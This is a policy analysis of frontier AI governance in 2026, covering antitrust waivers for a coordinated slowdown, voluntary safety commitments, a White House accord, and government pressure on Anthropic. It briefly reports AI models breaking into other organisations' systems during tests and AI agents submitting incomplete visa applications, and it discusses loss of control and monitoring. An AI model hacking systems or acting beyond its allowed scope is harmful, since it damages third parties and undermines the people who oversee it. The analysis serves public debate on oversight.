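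Jonathan Kanter, Woodward's predecessor under Biden, also saw no need for an exemption, saying that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether a waiver could strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules under a waiver.

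The lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, followed on 18 September. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' public replies as acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

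The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or minutes, and they may have trouble proving that a few supportive statements amounted to an agreement. They also have to show that a slowdown cost them money. The Supreme Court has long protected companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition, so the request for a waiver was probably lawful in itself. But the suit gives every company's lawyers a new reason to tell executives to say less in public, including about their safety work.

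Congress had passed no new law on the subject by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios report. By then Amodei had published a second essay, proposing that Congress require developers to pause for 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Felstead had pointed out in June that a legal duty to stop would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

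### The case for an exemption

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect companies that share information, help one another or coordinate delays to deal with six kinds of risk. The risks include help with building weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over AI, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill with two House members in July. An article in Just Security supports it. The Law Reform Institute, through which the article's writers had developed an earlier proposal, advised the sponsors.

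The main argument for the bill is that some precautions help only if everyone takes them. If three companies have equally capable models and one sells its model to everybody, the other two do little for safety by holding theirs back. A company might also give government testers 90 days with a new model, but not if its rivals gave them only 30 and reached the market two months earlier.

Under the bill, the companies would bear the burden of proving that they acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce one of the listed risks. They would also have to keep shared information from being used for other purposes and notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. The department could still ask a court to stop conduct that seemed likely to increase the risk.

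These safeguards would make abuse harder, but they might not satisfy careful lawyers. Almost any delay helps some company commercially, so a company could struggle to prove that safety was its only purpose. The notification rule would also give officials more leverage over developers, because an administration that disliked a company could challenge its agreement and leave a similar one alone.

### The case against an exemption

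In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) oppose the idea outright and call the request a ruse, though they accept that safety talks should take place and propose ways to structure them.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November survey of its panel of antitrust specialists, most respondents also opposed a statutory exemption. The most common view was that the agencies should issue guidance instead. One respondent pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another thought agencies could correct bad guidance more easily than Congress could correct a bad law. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

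Guidance would probably be enough for sharing incident data and designing tests, since both are likely to be lawful already and companies mainly need reassurance. It would not be enough for a coordinated slowdown, because an agency's promise not to sue would not change what the Sherman Act prohibits or bind state attorneys general and private plaintiffs. One panellist who favoured guidance still warned against inviting agencies and courts to weigh safety against lost competition, because *Professional Engineers* may forbid it.

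A slowdown by agreement between rivals probably needs a statute. If Congress has to act anyway, requiring a pause has two advantages over exempting private agreements from antitrust law. A required pause would cover companies that did not want to join, and elected officials would decide how long it lasted. An exemption is easier to draft and would let companies adapt their agreements faster to new dangers, but it would leave them largely free to decide whether to join and how long to pause.

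### Is antitrust law the real obstacle?

There is good evidence that companies worry about antitrust law. Meserole told Congress so, and Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say the same in private. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, predicted in 2024 that company lawyers would allow little cooperation between ordinary employees without guidance or a safe harbour. The prediction is plausible because companies had also held back from sharing cybersecurity information that the agencies considered lawful to share.

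But no public account identifies an AI safety project that a developer planned and then dropped on legal advice. The closest example is Meserole's description of a conversation about distillation that never took place. The lack of an example is weak evidence against the companies' claim, since they keep legal advice confidential and a cautious employee may never propose such a project. It does make the claim hard to check, and most of the people making it want the law to change.

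The developers' conduct suggests that they have more freedom to work together than the debate over a waiver implies. Anthropic was already drafting its severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google in June. OpenAI talked to its rivals for weeks without a waiver. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than that debate suggests.

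Antitrust law therefore seems to be a real barrier to joint delays and limits on training, but a much weaker excuse for failing to share information about incidents or agree on tests. Rivalry could explain some of that failure. Just Security, which describes antitrust fears as a central obstacle, acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating. A developer that wanted to show that antitrust law was stopping it could publish a specific plan and ask the Justice Department to review it. If the department refused or took a year to answer, the case for changing the law would be much stronger.

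## Voluntary commitments made under threat of regulation

A company can promise almost anything about its own conduct without the antitrust risk that an agreement between rivals carries. Since 2023, frontier developers have promised governments and the public that they will test their models, guard them against theft and, in some cases, stop building a model that becomes too dangerous. No law required most of these promises when the companies made them. In the 1990s, when polluting companies began promising to cut emissions further than the law required, economists asked why and attributed much of this behavior to fear of a stricter law.

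### The price of a promise

In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modeled a firm that bargains with a regulator over pollution while a legislature may impose a mandate. Both can gain from a deal, because the firm reduces its risk of a costly law and the regulator secures an improvement that might otherwise not happen. How much the firm gives up depends on how likely the law is and which side has more bargaining power.

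A simplified version needs four quantities. A mandate would cost the company L. Its probability is p if the company promises nothing and q if it makes a promise, which costs v to keep. Without the promise the company expects to pay pL, and with it v + qL, so it gains from promising when

v < (p − q)L

Suppose a mandate would cost a company $100 million, and a voluntary commitment would cut the probability of that mandate from 40% to 10%. The company gains from making the commitment if it costs less than $30 million. If the probability started at 15% and still fell to 10%, the limit would be $5 million. A company therefore has less reason to make costly commitments when regulation is less likely.

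The promise may also prevent a law that would have done more. Suppose the law would bring the public a benefit of B, and the promise would bring b if no law follows. In the first example, the public can expect 0.4B without the promise and 0.1B + 0.9b with it. The public therefore loses from the deal unless the promise delivers at least a third of the law's benefit. This calculation assumes that the company keeps its word.

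John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) are more optimistic in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so a firm can prevent a campaign by voluntarily doing enough that citizens no longer find it worthwhile. Under some conditions this leaves everyone better off, counting what they save by avoiding the political fight. They also found that American companies cut toxic emissions faster in states with more members of conservation groups, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. Those states probably differed in other ways too, but the finding is consistent with the theory.

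When several companies face the same threat of regulation, each has a reason to let the others make the promises. Suppose a law would cost each of five developers $100 million, and their promises together lower its probability by 30 percentage points, 6 points each. Each promise is then worth $6 million to the company that makes it and $30 million to the five together. This may be why governments prefer to collect signatures from a whole industry on one day.

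Companies also have reasons other than regulation to make voluntary commitments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practice attracts staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. If he is right, the benefit to hiring can make a commitment worthwhile even when there is no chance of regulation.

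### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

Seven developers made eight promises to the Biden White House in July 2023, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect model parameters, reward outsiders who find flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, report what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI to help solve public problems. Several promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies said the commitments would last until regulation covered the same issues.

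*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) used a detailed rubric and only public evidence to score how well 16 companies had kept the eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model parameters, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A zero could mean poor security or good security that the company never described, so the public could not tell whether most of the signatories had kept that promise.

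At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further by promising to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 that would define intolerable levels of risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Other companies joined later.

Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the frameworks set neither a numerical limit on acceptable risk nor a capability level at which the company would stop development.

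The frameworks were weakest on halting training runs, the most expensive promise made in Seoul. Companies did far more of the much cheaper work of testing models and publishing documents. This fits the theory well, especially as the prospect of federal regulation receded after Trump took office in January 2025. But a company might also have left out a stopping point because nobody knew how to measure one.

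California later required the kind of frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul, and its legislature cited the companies' own practice. Voluntary commitments can make regulation more likely by showing legislators that a rule is workable.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic had made the clearest promise to pause training, committing in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to do so if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced the policy with one that no longer obliges it to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

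Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that politicians had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth, and that safety had made little progress at the federal level. The second reason is close to an admission that the policy had relied on the eventual arrival of rules for every developer. Once such rules looked unlikely, there was little commercial reason to keep an expensive unilateral promise.

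The evidence suggests that the Pentagon's ultimatum, which Hegseth gave Amodei on the same day, did not cause the policy change. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a goal from the new policy with the date 19 February, five days before the meeting. The Pentagon was also complaining about limits on how it could use Claude, and a promise about when to stop training did not affect those limits.

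The new policy relies on published goals that Anthropic can revise. One goal was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the outside researchers the company pays to look for them. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027, said it had "moderate confidence" of success, and reported finishing on 6 October. Goals like this let the company be honest about its uncertainty and make it easy to check whether it met its deadline. But they commit Anthropic to much less than the old pledge did, because it can miss or modify a goal and keep training.

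### The White House accord

By September 2026 the pressure had returned. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, mostly during tests. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces the wording of its four duties:

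1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

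The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that it might one day make sense to turn the four duties into law. For now, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

The accord is stronger on outside checking than the 2023 commitments, which asked for external testing of models but not for an audit of the company's controls. It does less for public transparency, because none of its four duties involves publishing anything, whereas the 2023 signatories promised to report their models' abilities and limits publicly. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose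 an auditor and agree on the method with it, so two clean reports may mean different things. The deadlines for hiring auditors and setting minimum standards came only in December.

President Trump was openly hostile to new safety rules, so the model would predict promises that require little of companies, and most of the accord does require little of companies this size. But the threat of regulation also came from states, which were passing laws, and from Congress, which the November elections might change, and did. An agreement also gave Trump an answer to people who wanted legislation.

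Whether the accord forestalls a law will depend on how officials describe it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who still advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility". If Sacks's view prevails, the signatories will have lowered q while giving up very little.

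### When a broken promise becomes deception

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The agency has used this power for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies, even though no general federal law required them to have such policies.

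The FTC's easiest case against a frontier developer would involve a false statement about the present. If a company told customers that an outside auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could easily call that deception. A promise about the future is harder to enforce. A company that sincerely promised to pause and later publicly changed its mind has not obviously misled anyone. The agency would also need to show that the promise mattered to customers, and many people who pay for a chatbot have never read the developer's safety framework.

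The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and then seek heavy penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook agreed to a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it.

This kind of liability gives a promise more weight, but it also gives lawyers a reason to weaken the wording. Suppose keeping a promise would cost $25 million, below the $30 million ceiling in the earlier example. If there is also a 10% chance that the company fails to keep it and pays $100 million, the expected cost rises to $35 million, and the company should either stay silent or choose words it can hardly break. "We will pause" becomes "we aim to maintain appropriate safeguards", and it is hard to prove that a company violated a duty to have "robust" controls, the word used in the accord. But legislators may notice the difference, and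 an unenforceable promise should be less likely to dissuade them from passing a law.

On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned AI safety and had been under way for weeks. An inquiry that broad could cover both the summer's break-ins and the companies' statements to customers about their safeguards.

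Investors' ability to sue over misleading statements has also constrained Anthropic since it went public. Its share prospectus listed as a risk that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. That disclosure protects the company from investors who might complain when it keeps its commitments.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration has meanwhile started asking the companies for more than they signed up to. The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan counts the force's 120 days from that date, which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement on 4 October puts it at 1 February.

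The task force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biological and other dual-use risks, and on control of models and accountability for them. Participants at the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a group working on the accord.

Incident reporting is the most concrete plan. None of the accord's four duties requires a company to tell the government when something goes wrong. The task force wants early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and may make reporting compulsory. Clayton cited a case, described by MeriTalk (2026), in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He rejected the idea that an agent's independence excuses its developer,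 saying "If your product does that, you are responsible".

Companies may be reluctant to report incidents because of who is in charge. Emil Michael, who is building the reporting system, wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. Andrew Ferguson, another leader of the task force, heads the FTC, which is investigating the same developers. A company that reports an incident may therefore be giving evidence to an official who is investigating it or one it is fighting in court. Published rules on how agencies may use the reports would help, as would some protection for companies that report promptly.

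Mandatory reporting would also suggest that voluntary promises don't always prevent laws. Clayton presents the accord as the foundation for further demands, so the companies may have taken on a voluntary commitment and still ended up with a legal requirement.

### What developers ask of government

Amodei had been asking for binding rules since at least June. He then wanted Trump's executive order to go further and require tests for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would also require developers to publish regular risk reports and hire independent evaluators. The word "pacing", which came to mean a deliberate slowdown, was in use by July, when a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared.

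In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. Second, democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of development. Third, the United States would seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would match it.

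The sequel, published on 30 November, set out five principles for a federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

- Developers would assess risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would also disclose serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test and audit models. Officials could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, following a clear procedure.
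- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A developer would wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and officials could extend the wait.
- Safety standards would rise with a model's abilities, and officials could stop the training or deployment of a model that fell short.

The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. If each new model helped build the next within days, people might have no time to find out how any of them would behave. The wait would give human researchers a minimum period to study each model.

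Amodei also wants the law to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have obeyed the law. His position on state laws has changed. In its June framework, Anthropic accepted that a federal law could displace state rules on the safety matters it covered. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should set a minimum that states are free to exceed in most areas. Zvi Mowshowitz, usually a severe critic, agrees with him on both liability and state laws in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), though he still considers Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

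Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. It argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, because people might lose control of even a system that behaves as intended if nobody could understand it. The limits could rise as safeguards improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. The first test would be whether people can reliably monitor the model's behaviour.

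They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next pieces of text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ and will publish its own progress, although the figures are commercially sensitive.

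Calculating perplexity takes little compute, but perplexity alone would make a poor legal limit. The result depends on which text the model predicts and how it divides that text into pieces, so companies would need a common method and a secret set of documents. A model can also become much more capable through practice at tasks, better tools or more time to reason, without predicting text any better. OpenAI proposes to combine perplexity with other evaluations, and Altman called the plan a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

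The two proposals differ most in who would enforce them. Amodei wants officials to be able to stop a company. Altman and Brockman ask other developers to adopt common standards. They do not ask Congress for a law in this document, although OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules in September. Their version depends more on trust between rivals, and firm joint limits would raise the antitrust problem.

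### What companies have done alone

Both companies have already acted on part of what they recommend.

| Measure | Done without a law | What the company still asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators; OpenAI has promised to | Anthropic: evaluators at every frontier developer, and compulsory testing |
| Training | Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks; OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September | Anthropic: power for officials to stop unsafe training |
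| Use of new models in AI research | Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait | Anthropic: 60 to 90 days for everyone |
| Release | Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models; OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic: power for officials to block a release |
| Limits on capability | OpenAI decided to publish its perplexity over time | OpenAI: common thresholds across the industry |

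Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect its model's parameters and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) summarises notes in which CEO Dario Amodei acknowledges that this recovers some of the lost time.

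Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, replies that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training begins. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough and which research qualifies for the safety exemption from the 14-day wait. Meanwhile, it released updated versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading.

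The newsletter also found the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus, filed five weeks before the essay, that it was postponing a new model by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the company probably did postpone the model. The prospectus does not show what the delay cost, or whether a shortage of chips or staff would have delayed the model anyway.

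Embedded evaluators could settle some of these doubts if they are free to publish what they find. An evaluator with an employee's access could see the training schedule, check whether researchers respected the wait and notice if work labelled "safety" was improving the next model. Their independence depends largely on who pays them, who can dismiss them and whether the company can edit their reports. Under a voluntary scheme, the company sets those terms, which is a good reason to set them in law instead.

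The model of self-regulation does not easily explain why a company would ask for a law, since it treats a law as a cost. Part of the reason may be that acting alone costs more. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cites this cost in arguing for common standards. If a precaution costs a developer $20 million, plus $50 million in business lost to rivals that skip it, then a law that binds everyone and costs the developer $40 million would leave it $30 million better off. This applies only to a company that would have taken the precaution anyway, because for any other company the law is a new $40 million cost. Regulatory capture is another possible motive. A developer that keeps paying for its precautions while Congress does nothing therefore gives much better evidence of its intentions than one that only asks for rules.

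## The governance principles said to be at risk

When Anthropic and OpenAI ask for binding rules, they appeal to principles that critics accuse the government of breaking: officials should act under known rules, the public should be able to judge both companies and the state, a company may refuse some uses of its product, and AI should benefit people everywhere. The case that government pressure undermines these principles is much stronger for some than for others, and it depends heavily on the kind of pressure.

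### Government by known rules

On the night of the Fable recall, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company therefore accepted that the state should have this power but objected to how the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had used it.

Legal philosophers have objected to power that no rule controls on two main grounds. Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, listed eight requirements for law in *The Morality of Law* (1964). Rules should be general, published, forward-looking, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials should follow them. Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree when someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does, as with a slave whose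 master is kind.

The recall falls short on both accounts. Lutnick's letter concerned one company, he did not publish it, and it relied on a regulation that did not clearly cover the case. Governments often issue orders to single companies, such as car recalls, but the carmaker can usually look up the safety standard behind the order. Pettit's account also explains why lifting the controls after 18 days did not fully solve the problem. Lutnick kept the power to restore them, so Anthropic still depended on his goodwill.

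The usual reply is that governments need discretion in emergencies. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that rulers must sometimes act for the public good without a law because legislators are slow and cannot foresee everything. AI is a good example. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that a detailed law drafted in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks. Judges can be sympathetic to this argument too, as the D.C. Circuit was in April when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation.

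But a rule can make room for emergencies. Under the 2018 procurement act, as the D.C. Circuit describes it, an agency head facing an urgent threat can act first, but must then give the supplier notice and a chance to respond "as soon as practicable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed a more open process when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, three days after the plane's second fatal crash. The emergency order took effect at once, and the agency published both the order and its reasons. Lutnick had a harder problem, because describing a flaw in a model might help attackers use it. He could still have published his legal authority and the conditions Anthropic had to meet. Just Security suggested that he also say whether other developers' models had similar weaknesses.

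The argument is therefore a valid objection to the recall and to the White House's unpublished review framework, but not to the state disclosure laws, which are general and public and took effect after companies had time to prepare.

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic is a mixed case. Anyone can read the statute, and a court reviewed the decision. But under the majority's reading, a supplier's motive is irrelevant, so the statute could cover nearly every large developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The Northern District of California noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The secretary must still find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but if judges readily accept that finding, he is almost as free to choose a target as he would be without a published rule.

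### Public accountability

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes a federal law, lists public accountability among the strengths of free societies. It says private companies acting alone should not decide how society manages the most serious AI risks. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability more exactly, as a relationship in which someone has to explain their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and consequences may follow.

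By this definition, confidential testing makes a developer more accountable to officials but does little to make it accountable to the public, who hear neither the company's explanation nor the officials' response. Suppose government testers find that a model is unusually good at attacking power grids, and officials let the company release it anyway. Customers and voters cannot hold the company or the officials responsible, because they do not know there was a decision to make.

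It can also be unclear who made a decision. The Cairo Review describes the Fable episode as an apparent improvisation by cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House, in which it was not settled who had authority over the release. It also reports that the Commerce Department took down a web page about its new testing agreements shortly after posting it.

Defenders of confidentiality reply that the public does not have to see everything if its representatives do. Most voters will never read an intelligence report, but legislators, judges and auditors with security clearances can read it for them. Each of these has limits:

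- Members of Congress asked Lutnick what authority he had used for the recall, but a letter from four members cannot compel an answer. A subpoena generally needs the support of a committee or its chair.
- Courts have done better. The public can read the Pentagon's internal memo about Anthropic because the company sued. Nobody brought a case over the recall, so no judge examined it.
- Auditors can check whether a company's controls work. They usually have no mandate to judge the officials who receive their findings.

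American surveillance law shows that secret programmes can go wrong even when people with security clearances oversee them. From 2006, a secret court approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records under a public statute. Some members of Congress knew about the programme, but the public did not know how the court was interpreting the statute until Edward Snowden leaked one of its orders in 2013. In 2015, an ordinary federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised the programme. The secret court's judges had heard mainly from the government, and people who might have challenged their interpretation did not know it existed.

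The reply is convincing for technical details but much less so for the rules, the name of the decision-maker and the outcome, which the public needs to know to judge anyone. Government pressure in 2026 often left all three unclear. Accountability was already incomplete before that pressure began, because developers were becoming more secretive and officials knew less about unreleased models than they did later.

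### Freedom to refuse

Amodei stated this principle in February, a day before the Pentagon's deadline. According to the federal district court for the Northern District of California, he accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide Claude on the Pentagon's terms. He was claiming a right to decline two uses of Claude and to explain why in public.

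Courts similarly let the government restrict the speech of its employees and contractors more than that of ordinary citizens, because an employer or a buyer needs to get work done. Under the test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), judges weigh the value of the speech against that need. The government wanted Judge Rita Lin to apply this test to Anthropic. She refused, because a permanent ban by every agency and a boycott of unrelated business went far beyond a customer's choice of supplier. She thought officials were making an example of the company to deter others. She also found that Anthropic would win even under the *Pickering* test.

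The main objection is the Pentagon's argument that unelected executives should not limit an elected government. How persuasive this is depends on how the company limits the government:

1. It refuses to sell. Officials keep full control of their forces and can buy elsewhere.
2. It sells under a contract that forbids some uses. Officials know the limits and can reject the contract.
3. It sells a model that it has trained to refuse some tasks. Officials may discover a refusal only when they need the model, because nobody can list everything it will decline.
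4. It keeps the ability to change the model or switch it off after the sale. An executive could then overrule a commander in the middle of an operation.

The objection is weak in the first two cases and very strong in the last. Anthropic's two limits were contractual, so they are an example of the second case. The Pentagon worried about the fourth case, but the government later dropped that claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

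That left trained refusals and updates that Anthropic might supply later. Any buyer of a language model could reasonably worry about both. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If that opacity were enough to exclude a supplier, the Pentagon could buy almost no language models.

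Judge Karen Henderson wrote in her dissent that, under the ruling, a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic made much the same argument when it asked for a rehearing. A company that refuses risks its business with every defence contractor, which leaves it little freedom to do so.

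A refusal would be more troubling if Anthropic were the only possible supplier of something the country needed. Congress passed the Defense Production Act partly for such cases. But the Pentagon had other suppliers, so it is difficult to argue that Anthropic was forcing its terms on an elected government.

The argument that companies should be free to refuse uses of their models succeeds against the government-wide ban and the boycott, but not against Anthropic's loss of its own contract. Whether it succeeds against the narrower designation is more debatable. A fair rule would let a company refuse any use as long as it describes its model's trained refusals, lets the buyer test them before signing, and keeps no secret means of changing the model afterwards.

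### International cooperation and shared benefit

Before any government had much interest in frontier AI, researchers had written down the principle that it should benefit everyone. The Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference in California, called for AI to "benefit and empower as many people as possible" and for superintelligence to serve all humanity "rather than one state or organization". A year later, OpenAI promised in its Charter to use any influence over advanced AI for the benefit of all and to work with other institutions on AI's global problems, but neither the Charter nor the Asilomar principles bind governments.

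The recall made access depend on nationality even inside the United States, because export law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's country. A Canadian engineer who had helped build Fable could have lost access to it. Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality.

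A rule like this excludes the roughly 96% of the world's people who are not American, and nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse the model. The rule would let an American criminal keep using it but block the security team of a hospital in Toronto. Nationality is a somewhat better guide if the danger is espionage, though a foreign agency could borrow or buy an American's account.

The effect on trust between states is harder to measure. The Cairo Review argues that if Washington treats frontier AI as an asset to keep from China, Beijing will see every link between a developer and the US government as containment, and every safety standard as a possible way to exclude Chinese companies. It also predicts that unpredictable American restrictions will make Chinese open-weight models more attractive. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework*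 (2026) appeared three days after the directive and referred to a "new policy turn". Alarm about a model can also encourage talks. The Cairo Review reports that Mythos was the main reason a dialogue on governing frontier models came up at the May summit in Beijing.

Supporters of controls can reply that sharing AI's benefits does not require sharing its most dangerous abilities. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises only five states as nuclear powers, but promises the others help with peaceful nuclear technology if they give up weapons and accept inspections. Those other governments know what they have to do and what they get in return, but foreign organisations that wanted Mythos 5 in June had no published conditions to meet. Beneficial and harmful uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology, since a model that finds a flaw for a defender can find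 the same flaw for an attacker.

Developers have not fully followed the principle themselves. OpenAI asks for both international cooperation on safety and tighter export controls on chips in the same section of its proposal. The Cairo Review criticises Anthropic for combining the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety rules with the separate claim that the United States should keep a decisive lead over China. Someone could easily accept the first claim without the second.

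The argument succeeds against using nationality as the main test for access, but it is much weaker against short restrictions based on what a model can do and who plans to use it. The claim that the recall damaged trust between states is plausible, but so far it rests mostly on prediction.

### Where the principles conflict

More public detail can weaken security. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that an organisation that tested every developer's unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Two of them are former government AI advisers, at the National Security Agency and the standards institute NIST. They propose three levels of disclosure: the public would see ratings, the developer would receive confidential findings, and classified details of what the model can do would stay within government. They want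 these levels defined in advance because national security designations tend to expand when nobody defines them. Someone would still have to decide what belongs at each level, and an official might choose the most secret one to hide an embarrassing result.

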